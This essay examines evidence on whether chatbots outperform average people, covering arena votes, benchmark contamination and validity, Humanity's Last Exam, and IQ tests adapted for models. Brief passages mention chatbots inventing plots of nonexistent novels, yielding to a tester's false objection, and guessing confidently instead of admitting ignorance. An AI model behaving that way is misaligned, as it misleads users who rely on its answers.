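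A chatbot that converses well may still be repeating parts of its training text. Block suggests that a simpler machine could combine a small store of conversations with a few of ELIZA's tricks and do about as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation. A famous riddle or common interview question appears in the training text many times, often with the answer. A good reply to one of these is much weaker evidence of intelligence than a good reply to a question nobody has asked before.

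### Votes for the better answer

Preference votes collect the impressions of many users. A voter reads two chatbots' answers to the same question and picks the better one, usually without knowing which chatbot wrote which. Websites turn the votes into ratings like those in chess. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

The votes do contain information about ability. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) paid 2,104 people to compare four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model with GPT-3.5 on more than 13,000 questions and conversations. The researchers compared these preferences with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks. For most kinds of question, the models people preferred also had higher scores. But four models from one family are weak evidence for a correlation.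 The larger ones were probably both more accurate and better at writing, so we can't tell from this result which of the two the voters were rewarding.

In practice they reward both. Someone who asks about a tax rule usually doesn't know the answer, so they have to judge each reply by how clear, complete and confident it sounds. In 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena, the best-known voting site, began publishing rankings that adjust for length and formatting, because both affected the votes. Schaeffer and colleagues also found exceptions to the general pattern. Preferences on open-ended factual questions had no clear relation to most benchmark scores, and the relation was negative for questions designed to provoke dishonest answers.

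The more basic limitation is that the voters compare chatbots only with other chatbots. Because no person writes any of the answers, a chatbot could top the list without being better than the average person at anything.

### A chatbot's statements about itself

Some users ask the chatbot how smart it is. Jones and Bergen's experiment is a good reason to ignore the answer, because what a model writes about itself depends on its training and instructions. They note that a language model without instructions would fail the Turing test by admitting to being an AI. When the instructions give it a persona, the same model presents itself as a young person who uses slang.

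A chatbot learns how to describe its own intelligence from its training. The training text contains many people's opinions about how smart AI is, and developers can then train the model to sound modest or confident. The text normally doesn't include the model's own test results, because nobody can test a model before it exists. If a chatbot claims an IQ of 130, the number may be a guess or an older model's score. It may also come from a web search, in which case readers can check the page it came from.

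Asking for a prediction is more useful. A tester can show the chatbot 20 problems, ask how many it will get right, and then have it solve them. This tests whether the chatbot can judge its own limits, and the tester can give people the same task.

### A conversation that tests something

*Understanding Is a Process* recommends testing several aspects of understanding one after another, and looking at where a system fails as well as where it succeeds. A conversation can do some of this if the tester prepares. The tester mainly needs new problems whose answers they can check.

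Suppose four people share one shower and need 15 minutes each. Ana must be finished by 7:15 and Ben by 7:45. Carla can't start before 7:30, and Dan insists on going directly after Carla. What is the earliest time all four can be done? The answer is 8:00, since Carla and Dan take the half hour from 7:30 and Ana and Ben can go before them.

Follow-up questions often reveal more than the first one. Suppose the tester adds that Ben can't start before 7:20. Ben then showers until 7:35, Carla until 7:50 and Dan until 8:05. A chatbot that only matched the first problem to a familiar pattern might stick to 8:00. The tester can also object that 8:00 must still be possible and see whether the chatbot defends the right answer or gives in. Another test is to ask for the plot of a novel that doesn't exist and see whether the chatbot invents one.

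Strong models will get most puzzles of this difficulty right, so the set should also include harder problems from a field the tester knows well, as well as tasks that people find easy, such as Kelly and colleagues' picture of coffee mugs. The tester should write down the questions and the scoring rule beforehand and count every answer, because people tend to remember brilliant replies better than dull failures.

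Several people should then answer the same questions, including the follow-ups. If the chatbot gets nine out of ten and the people average eight, the tester has learned very little about who is better, because nine out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. A fair comparison needs many more questions than people would tolerate in a chat.

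## Reading a benchmark or exam score

A benchmark supplies the hundreds of questions that a chat can't, along with a fixed answer key, so a score is better evidence than an impression. But it still takes several steps to get from "the chatbot scored 90% on this test" to "the chatbot is smarter than the average person":

1. The score is correct.
2. The questions were new to the model.
3. The test measures the ability it is named after, such as reasoning or legal skill.
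4. The ability carries over to other kinds of task.
5. Average people did worse on the same questions under the same conditions.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. If each step had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five would be right only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a claim can be weak even when every step looks fairly safe.

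### Errors in the score

Answer keys contain mistakes. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) checked the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. They had students from top US universities solve samples of 200 questions, then asked the question writers about apparent errors. They estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers. A model that always gave the answer experts prefer might therefore score only about 85%.

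Reported error rates for benchmarks can also mislead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives an error rate of 42% for GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. But the chart behind this number is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means that a statistical method picked out the 50 most suspicious questions and 21 of them (42%) were faulty. The share of faulty questions in the whole test would then be much lower.

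The scoring rule also matters, because a test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. A person who admits not knowing the answer to a question by leaving it blank gets no credit. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an article by a company that tests AI models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on a test of factual knowledge. It also had a "hallucination rate" of 59%, meaning that it guessed 59% of the time when it didn't know the answer.

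Small differences between scores often mean nothing. In late November 2026, the models in second, third and fourth place on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* had scores of 46.50%, 46.44% and 46.12%, each with a margin of error of about two points, which is too large to tell which of the three is best.

### Questions the model has seen before

A student who saw the exam paper the night before may get 90% without knowing the subject. A language model may likewise score well if its training data contained the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called **contamination**. This can happen without cheating, because developers collect training text from the web, where people post benchmarks and discuss the answers.

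*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, considers contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. It also describes a less obvious form, in which developers who want a high score on a popular benchmark keep the methods that raise it and drop the others. After a few years their models are unusually well suited to that test, even if none of them trained on its questions.

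According to Stanford HAI, critics in 2025 accused Meta of tuning special versions of its Llama 4 model to climb the rankings and said the company may have trained on test data. Meta disputed this. Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes because they can't search the training data.

To check whether a model has already seen a test's questions, a tester can give it new ones. Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 published questions right (90%) but only 160 of 200 newly written ones (80%). Luck alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 tries. The new questions might simply be harder, so the tester should also give both sets to people who have seen neither. If the people do equally well on both and the model doesn't, the model probably saw the published questions in training.

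GSM8K seems to be a case of this. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, and they conclude that contamination has probably helped raise GSM8K scores over time. They still consider the benchmark a generally valid test of grade-school math.

Many testers now keep questions secret from the start. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists five of the nine benchmarks averaged in the current Intelligence Index as private, and those five carry 60% of the weight. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam also hold back a private set of questions to check for contamination. But Scale Labs publishes no scores on that set, so readers of the leaderboard can't see whether models do worse on the private questions.

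Another method is to reword published questions or change their numbers, so that a memorized answer no longer fits. The results need careful interpretation, because models can get reworded questions wrong for other reasons. The experiment with easy questions by Kelly and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and compared the share of families a model could solve at least sometimes with the share it solved every time. Across 18 models, the gap ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent to 80.1 points for the least consistent.

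Leakage probably doesn't explain these gaps, because the questions were new and about 80% of them remain unpublished. Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap. A model that is right 97% of the time will be right on all four independent attempts only about 89% of the time (0.97^4). A drop on reworded questions is therefore weak evidence of contamination unless it is clearly larger than the same model's drop on reworded versions of new questions.

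### Whether the test measures what its name promises

**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A bathroom scale gives accurate, repeatable numbers, but they don't measure fitness. A "reasoning" benchmark may have the same problem if a model can answer the questions from memory.

Bean and colleagues explain how this can happen with AIME, a US high-school math competition that many AI companies use as a benchmark. Students take it without a calculator, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles the same kind of problem with large, awkward numbers. GSM8K has a different ambiguity. Its creators present it as a way to probe "informal reasoning", but the score doesn't distinguish between failures caused by misreading the text, reasoning badly or making an arithmetic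 mistake.

To find out how common such problems are, Bean and colleagues searched six leading conferences for papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced new benchmarks. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, a language model cut these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. Nearly all of these had a weakness in at least one area.

| What the paper did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
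| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared the models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even when a paper gave a definition, it was often open to dispute, since nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Another common fault was choosing questions because they were easy to get, which was part of the selection method in 27.0% of the benchmarks and the whole method in another 12.3%.

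The percentages are approximate, since two experts who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately well. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, including some that are in the news. But the main faults are so widespread that a somewhat different count wouldn't change the overall conclusion. A benchmark with "reasoning" in its title may not measure reasoning.

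The same caution applies to the Intelligence Index. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on it, according to Artificial Analysis. The score is a weighted average of results on coding, science, office work, and general knowledge and reasoning. It is not an IQ or a percentile, and no point on the scale represents the average person.

### What passing the bar exam shows

Professional exams seem to avoid the problem of validity because society already trusts them. We let people practice law partly because they passed the bar exam, so a chatbot that passes might seem as good as a lawyer.

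Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reject this inference in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). They argue that we can predict that a student who passes a law exam will be a competent lawyer, because the understanding a person needs for the exam carries over to the job. A model that passes has shown that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, but not that it could counsel a nervous client or use judgment in an ambiguous situation.

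As with chess and conversation, we can infer a person's other abilities from an exam score because people's abilities tend to go together. Someone who can pass the bar exam can nearly always also remember what a client said last week and notice when a story is inconsistent, so the exam doesn't have to test these abilities. We also have long experience of how people who passed turned out as lawyers. Neither reason applies to a model, so the same score can support different conclusions about a person and a chatbot. Psychologists study this problem as measurement invariance.

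Riemer and Peter also claim that for AI such a test measures only performance on the test itself. This is too strong if the questions are new. Suppose the examiners write 200 new questions and a model gets 90% of them right. It can't have memorized the answers, so it must be able to apply legal rules to new facts, at least when someone describes them clearly in writing. Most people don't have this ability. Someone who wants to know whether a landlord may keep a deposit would have good reason to ask this model before asking a random neighbor. But the score doesn't show that the model can practice law, which would take evidence from legal work.

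Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead its own index of AI capabilities, so high benchmark scores had not fully carried over to this work. But Epoch's employees are specialists, so the result is evidence about whether these models can replace them, not about how the models compare with the average person.

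A chatbot can do well on a hard task and badly on one that looks much easier. Stanford HAI notes that a Google model solved enough problems for a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. But on a test of reading analog clocks, the best model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Newer models may well read clocks better, but the example still shows that a high score on one task can be a poor guide to performance on another.

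### The missing human score

In the review by Bean and colleagues, the experts recorded a human baseline for 146 benchmarks and none for 305. (The total of 451 is slightly more than the number of papers, but the share with a baseline is about a third either way.) For the two-thirds without one, a score of 90% can't support any claim about how a chatbot compares with people.

An answer key can't substitute for people's actual answers, even on questions about everyday life. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on matters such as irony, humor, morality and social situations, and gave them to 117 online workers. On average, the workers' answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, about whether a remark is supportive, they matched 45% of the time, which is worse than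 flipping a coin. For example, the key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but the workers gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

A model that scored 90% on these benchmarks would be 20 points ahead of the workers, but it would be odd to call it socially smarter for that reason, because part of its lead would come from agreeing with the people who wrote the answer key on questions where most other people disagree with them. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective topics, so the problem should be much smaller in math or geography, where a majority can simply be wrong.

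### Humanity's Last Exam

News reports often use Humanity's Last Exam to measure how close AI is to human intelligence. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI created it because models had begun to score above 90% on older tests. Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, contributed questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. The questions cover more than 100 subjects, with 41% in mathematics. One requires knowing how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports, and another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

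The organizers selected the questions for being hard for AI, as Phan and colleagues describe:

1. Contributors tried each question on several leading models. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, in case it had guessed.
2. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that defeated the models.
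3. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped to improve these, which left about 6,000 candidates.
4. Organizers and experts approved the final questions, and later removed some that had errors or that a web search could easily answer. They published 2,500 and kept others private.

The low scores at the start were therefore largely a result of how the questions were selected. If the organizers had kept only questions the models got right, the same models would have scored close to 100%.

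| Model | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | At launch, early 2025 | 2.7% |
| o1 | At launch, early 2025 | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2026 | 38.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 55.5% |

The last score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which uses only the 2,158 questions without images, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. On the full set, the top score at Scale Labs in late November 2026 was 54.8%. Artificial Analysis has since moved to HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions, and ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on it and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

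The average person would fail this exam badly. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each, so random guessing on those would earn at most 4.8% of the total on average (24% ÷ 5). The average person would get almost none of the other questions right. GPT-4o's score of 2.7% was therefore probably close to what the average adult would get, though many people took it as proof of how far AI lagged behind humans.

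The exam is nearly useless for placing a chatbot relative to the average person, because nearly everyone would score at the bottom of the scale. It can't distinguish an ordinary adult from a very bright one who studied something else. A model that scores 55% does beat the average person at answering such questions, but so would a model that scores 20%. Even the contributors would do poorly outside their own subjects. The exam compares the model with the combined knowledge of about 1,000 specialists, which no single person has.

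The rising scores show that models have become much better at hard academic questions with short, definite answers. Some of the gain may come from contamination, because the questions have been public since early 2025. Phan and colleagues list models released after that date separately for this reason. They also write that high accuracy alone would not suggest that a model could do research on its own or had reached AGI.

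### How quickly benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is **saturated** when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Stanford HAI found that tests meant to stay hard for years now reach this point within months. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best score rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025.

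In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index as saturated, although most non-experts can't answer its science questions even with web access. The same month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the new model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Humanity's Last Exam isn't saturated yet, but if experts dispute about 15% of its answers, the practical maximum is around 85%, and a score of 55% is nearly two-thirds of the way there. Its organizers released a revised version in September that corrected errors and replaced some easy questions with harder ones.

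Saturation, when many models score near the maximum, makes it hard to rank models but matters less for comparing them with the average person. If a model scores 98% on a sound test and a representative group of adults averages 60%, the model is better at those tasks, even if five other models also score 98%.

Researchers retire the tests that models have mastered and write new ones around what models still get wrong. This affects what the public hears, because there is always a recent benchmark with low scores. A headline that AI "fails" such a test may be accurate, but without a score for ordinary people on the same questions, neither a low score nor a 98% is good evidence of whether chatbots are smarter than the average person.

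## Reading an IQ score when the test-taker is a chatbot

Unlike most benchmarks, an IQ test comes with scores from a norm sample of people. But an IQ of 120 may not directly show that a chatbot is smarter than the average person, because psychologists designed these tests for people, who look at pictures, listen to an examiner and forget part of what they heard. Anyone who gives one to a chatbot usually has to drop or change some of it, but still compares the result with the scores of people who took the original version.

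### The parts that fit into text

Eka Roivainen, a clinical psychologist in Finland, gave ChatGPT part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale in 2023 and described the result in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*. The edition Roivainen used has 11 subtests. Five are nonverbal, and ChatGPT couldn't take them because it had no eyes or hands. Of the six verbal subtests, five work in writing:

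- Vocabulary asks for the meaning of words such as "gadget".
- Similarities asks how two things are alike, for example Harry Potter and Bugs Bunny.
- Information tests general knowledge, such as the capital of Ukraine.
- Comprehension asks practical questions, such as what to do if the television catches fire.
- Arithmetic has short problems, such as finding the average of three numbers.

Roivainen left out the sixth, Digit Span, in which the examiner reads out a series of numbers and the person repeats them from memory. The examiner could type the numbers into the chat, but they would still be in the model's input when it answered, so the task would be closer to copying than to remembering.

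The examiner scores the answers with a manual. Explaining "gadget" as "a thing like my phone" earns one point, and calling it a small device for a specific task earns two. ChatGPT's long answers easily earned full points. Roivainen had once taken the test and scored a little lower than ChatGPT, mainly because of very brief answers. The scoring therefore favors a chatbot that answers at length, whether or not it understands more.

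ChatGPT scored a verbal IQ of 155, higher than 99.9% of the 2,450 Americans in the norm sample. The exact number means little, because only about one person in 8,000 scores above 155 in a normal distribution and the norm sample probably included nobody at that level. ChatGPT also got the highest possible score on at least two subtests, and there were no harder questions to give it.

Roivainen then asked it for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't tell which Sebastian he meant. Roivainen concluded that IQ tests don't measure some aspects of intelligence. Another explanation is that the test works well for people but not for chatbots. Almost anyone with a verbal IQ of 155 would solve that riddle, so psychologists had no reason to put it in the test. The best models of 2026 rarely get questions this easy wrong, but it is still a problem to infer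 one ability from another.

### Puzzles described in words

The IQ scores in recent headlines mostly come from Maxim Lott's website TrackingAI, which uses visual puzzles rather than the Wechsler scale. In each of the 35 puzzles on the public Mensa Norway test, the test-taker sees a grid of shapes with one missing and picks the shape that completes the pattern.

Lott first showed the puzzles to chatbots as pictures, and they all failed. But ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. To separate bad reasoning from bad vision, Lott described every puzzle in words, precisely enough for a smart blind person to draw it (*AIs ranked by IQ*, 2024). With these descriptions, ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, for an estimated IQ of 85.

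Describing a visual puzzle in words changes the task. Part of solving the puzzle is noticing which features matter, and whoever writes "two black dots and a dashed line" has already picked some out. On the other hand, most people would find a page of such descriptions harder than the picture. The IQ conversion is based on people who saw pictures, so it doesn't quite fit a model that read text, and nobody knows how far off it is.

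Low scores also need careful interpretation. The Mensa Norway test gives no IQ below 85, so Lott extended the scale downward at three points per question. Random guessing averages 63.5 on this scale. In June 2025, the data-graphics site Voronoi (2025) published a TrackingAI ranking in which the picture-reading versions of GPT-4o and Grok-3 Think had IQs of 63 and 60. These models did no better than chance, whereas a person with an IQ of 63 can do many things that a random guesser can't.

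Models that read text held all of the top ten places in that ranking. A year later, the gap between text-reading and picture-reading models had closed, at least for the strongest models. The picture-reading version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored as high as the text version on TrackingAI's unpublished questions, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (ETtoday, 2026).

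### o3's two scores

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on Mensa Norway and 116 on TrackingAI's unpublished questions. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* put the higher score in its headline. About one person in 120 scores above 136, while about one in seven scores above 116.

There are several ways to read the 20-point gap:

1. **o3 had seen the questions.** The Mensa Norway test is public, so contamination is possible. If it happened, 116 is the better estimate of how o3 does on new puzzles, and the extra 20 points are partly memory.
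2. **o3 had practiced on similar puzzles.** It may never have seen these particular questions but have trained on many of the same style. The 136 would then reflect a real skill that carries over to other Mensa-style puzzles, but perhaps not to other kinds of pattern.
3. **The two scales don't match.** The unpublished questions may be harder than TrackingAI assumes, in which case 116 is too low. CryptoSlate complains that TrackingAI doesn't explain clearly how it converts scores to IQs. Giving both tests to the same group of people would show whether the scales agree.
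4. **It was luck.** Each score is an average of seven attempts, which evens out most of the variation between attempts, though not the luck of which puzzles are on the test. But at three points per question, 20 points is about seven puzzles out of 35, which is a lot to put down to luck.

Results for other models help to choose between these explanations:

| Model, April 2025 | Mensa Norway | Unpublished questions | Difference |
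|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro, text | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| o1 Pro, pictures | 86 | 97 | −11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |

Mismatched scales are at most part of the explanation, because they alone should cost every model roughly the same number of points on the unpublished questions. The actual differences vary widely, and o1 Pro even did better on the unpublished questions when it worked from pictures. Familiarity with the public test's exact questions or their style probably accounts for much of the rest, although it can't easily explain o1 Pro's result with pictures.

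For a claim about the average person, the 116 from the unpublished test is the safer score, since people who call a chatbot smart usually mean that it can handle unfamiliar problems. Both scores are above 100, so if that test's scale is roughly right, o3 was better than the average person at these puzzles, but not at the one-in-a-hundred level the headline suggested.

### The scores in 2026

By April 2026, the public Mensa Norway test could no longer rank the best models. Voronoi (2026) lists two models, Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the picture-reading version of GPT-5.4 Pro, at 145. The test doesn't give scores above that, so they may have reached its ceiling. IQ points mark ranks in a population, so the rise from 135 a year earlier can't show that an ability is growing exponentially, contrary to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026). The ceiling makes the rise even weaker evidence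 of such growth.

The unpublished questions are more informative. In July 2026, two versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on them, the first models to pass 130, according to ETtoday. Claude Fable 5 scored 130, and the next models scored between about 117 and 123. These scores predate the release of GPT-6 Astra. Lott predicted in 2024 that AIs would start to exceed 140 in 2026. That had happened on the public test by April, but not on the unpublished one by July.

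GPT-5.6 thus got the same score on unpublished questions that o3 had reached 15 months earlier only on public ones. This is strong evidence of progress at such puzzles, but it would be stronger if the questions were perfectly secret. Testers normally have to send the questions to a company each time they run its model, and CryptoSlate reports that TrackingAI's researchers don't rule out indirect exposure. Even without a leak, training on similar puzzles could have raised the scores.

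### One IQ for very uneven abilities

Sherif Abdelkarim and four colleagues used a broader test than Lott did. They gave 18 models an IQ test from 1996 with 14 sections covering words, numbers and pictures. The largest models got overall IQs of 111 to 131 and the smallest 89 to 110, according to Petrova's *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (2026).

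Scores varied widely by type of question. The best models scored an IQ of about 125 on the text questions but only about 103 on the visual ones. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly and 53% of the numerical ones. Every model scored zero on a section that required counting shapes hidden in a larger figure, and none got more than 20% on finding the missing number in a pattern.

Instructions also affected the score. Microsoft's Bing Chat had three modes, which used the same model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode had an estimated IQ of up to 132, and the other two scored lower. If asking a person to be creative raised their IQ score, we would doubt that the test measured anything stable.

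Although the study appeared in 2025, it tested an earlier generation of models, so the zero on hidden shapes is probably out of date. GPT-5.6's equal scores with text and pictures suggest that the visual gap has narrowed, though Lott's puzzles are only one kind of visual task. The study still shows why a chatbot's total IQ depends heavily on the mix of questions. A model that scores 125 on text and 103 on visual questions would look gifted on a test that is mostly text and average on one that is mostly pictures.

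### Measurement invariance

Suppose a math test includes a simple subtraction problem in a long paragraph about ferry timetables. Two students are equally good at math, but one is still learning English and gets the problem wrong because of the wording. For this student, the question is partly a reading test. A test has **measurement invariance** if people with the same ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. When a test lacks it, as this one does, people with the same score can differ in ability.

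Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a simple formula to make this precise:

score on question i = αᵢ + λᵢ × ability + noise

Here αᵢ reflects how easy the question is, and λᵢ, called the factor loading, measures how strongly the score depends on the ability. Researchers estimate these values separately for each group. If they differ, the same score can reflect different levels of ability in the two groups. For example, a chatbot that has memorized an answer will get the question right however well it reasons. Its λᵢ for reasoning is then zero, so its correct answer isn't evidence of reasoning, though the same answer from a person would be.

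To estimate the values for chatbots, researchers need a sample of them, but it isn't obvious what the sample should represent. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, according to Sühr and colleagues, but many were variants of a few originals. Testing 50 variants of one model is more like testing one person 50 times than testing 50 people.

### Where people and chatbots differ

A related method, **differential item functioning**, looks for single questions that favor one group. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied it to students and chatbots in 2026. For each question, the method works as follows:

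1. Add up each respondent's correct answers on all the *other* questions, as a measure of ability.
2. Compare students and chatbots whose totals are the same.
3. Flag the question if one group is clearly more likely to answer it correctly.

The researchers used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken, and the 40 math questions from a university entrance exam. They had six chatbots, a mix of older and newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, take each test 20 times.

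On the chemistry test, the two groups look similar overall. The students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%. The results for individual questions are very different:

| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% |
| 22 | 65.8% | 24.0% |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% |
| 20 | 55.2% | 100% |

One version of the method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 math questions. Some of these may be false alarms, especially since 120 attempts by six chatbots vary much less than attempts by 120 students. But gaps of more than 40 percentage points, some favoring the chatbots and others the students, are hard to dismiss, and they mean the choice of questions could decide which group scores higher.

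In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found similar differences on tasks psychologists use to study memory, attention and reasoning. They adapted 13 such tasks to text, gave them to 54 publicly downloadable models, and compared the results with published human data.

| Task | People correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat nine digits in order | 32.7% | 75.0% |
| Repeat three digits backward | 96.1% | 61.1% |
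| Name a color when the word shown matches it | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Name a color when the word shown is another color | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Work out what a story character wrongly believes | 98.3% | 77.2% |

A person who can repeat nine digits in order can almost certainly reverse three, but for these models, success on the harder task wasn't good evidence of success on the easier one. The digits stayed visible to the models, so the tasks didn't require memory, and Hou and colleagues warn that the results don't measure memory capacity.

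On the color task, people and models also both did worse when the word and the color conflicted, but people lost about 5 percentage points and the models 37. Reporting only that the models "show the human effect" would therefore be correct but misleading.

These results don't show how the best chatbots would do. Most of the 54 models were small, and 51 answered without the step-by-step reasoning that current chatbots often use. The other three did better than people at one part of a memory task on which most of the models did badly. Stronger models may have fewer weaknesses of this kind, but that needs testing, and a high total score wouldn't be enough to show it.

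### Should anyone give human tests to chatbots?

Sühr and colleagues think that people should stop giving IQ tests to chatbots. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that a chatbot can likewise get an IQ score without having the trait that the score stands for in people.

The clearest example is a personality test. People rate statements such as "I am outgoing" from 1 to 5, and the test reverses the scoring for opposite statements such as "I am quiet". A model that answers "strongly agree" to both gets a 5 and a 1, which average 3. People's average scores on the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that gives the same answer to every question appears to have a fairly normal personality.

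The example works less well for IQ tests because their questions, unlike personality questions, have right answers. A program that always picks the same option on the Mensa Norway test would score near the bottom. To score 136 on new puzzles, a model has to find the right shape many times, which it can't do by accident. A model with that score can therefore solve puzzles of this kind, whatever happens inside it.

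This reply justifies the same limited claim as a high score on new bar exam questions: the model can solve problems of this kind, and if it outscores a representative group of adults, it is better at them than the average adult. The claim doesn't require measurement invariance because it isn't about an underlying trait. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can offer insight into what models can do, but object mainly to treating the scores as measurements of intelligence.

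The objection applies fully to the next step, which is using the puzzle score to infer abilities that the puzzles don't test. As with the bar exam, the evidence for that inference comes from people, not chatbots. So "stop evaluating AI with human tests" goes too far, but it would be good advice to stop calling the result an IQ.

Some writers skip the test norms. *what ai scores while we can still keep score*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how rare a person must be to match an AI's achievement and converts that rarity to an IQ. About 7,000 young Americans qualify each year for the AIME, a math competition, out of roughly 4.1 million born in a given year. That is about one in 600, or an IQ of 144. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad corresponds to an IQ of 171.

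The arithmetic is right, but rarity isn't the same as intelligence. Many teenagers who could qualify never enter, and those who do have usually practiced for years. The method also gives absurd results for machines. A pocket calculator would have an IQ well above 144, because very few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads within a second.

### The general factor in people and in models

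All these attempts to infer overall intelligence from one test rely on the fact that people who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others. Ilić and Gignac report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

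In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman explained these correlations with a **general factor**, or *g*, that affects performance on every test. Researchers estimate it with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables that could produce the observed correlations. In people, the general factor accounts for about 40% to 50% of the variation in test scores. This is why a psychologist can learn a good deal from a few subtests about how a person would do on the others, and why Roivainen could write that a verbal IQ of 155 made ChatGPT look very intelligent by human standards.

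Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in language models. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. After removing many near-copies, they based their main analysis on 591. They used 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the analysis produced a strong general factor. Larger models tended to score higher on it, but the gains shrank as models grew.

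Correlated test scores don't by themselves show that language models have general intelligence of the human kind, because many different causes can make scores correlate. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the common cause in models may be the computing power used to train them. If so, a ranking of models by ability would largely be a ranking by budget, because a developer who spends more usually gets a model that is better at nearly everything.

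The results of Hou and colleagues fit this explanation. The 54 models' scores on the 13 tasks shared two main dimensions, and the larger one was closely tied to the models' size. Bigger models didn't consistently behave more like people, though one might expect them to if this dimension were the human general factor. Grouping the tasks as psychologists do, with memory tasks together and attention tasks together, predicted the scores of new model families no more reliably than random grouping.

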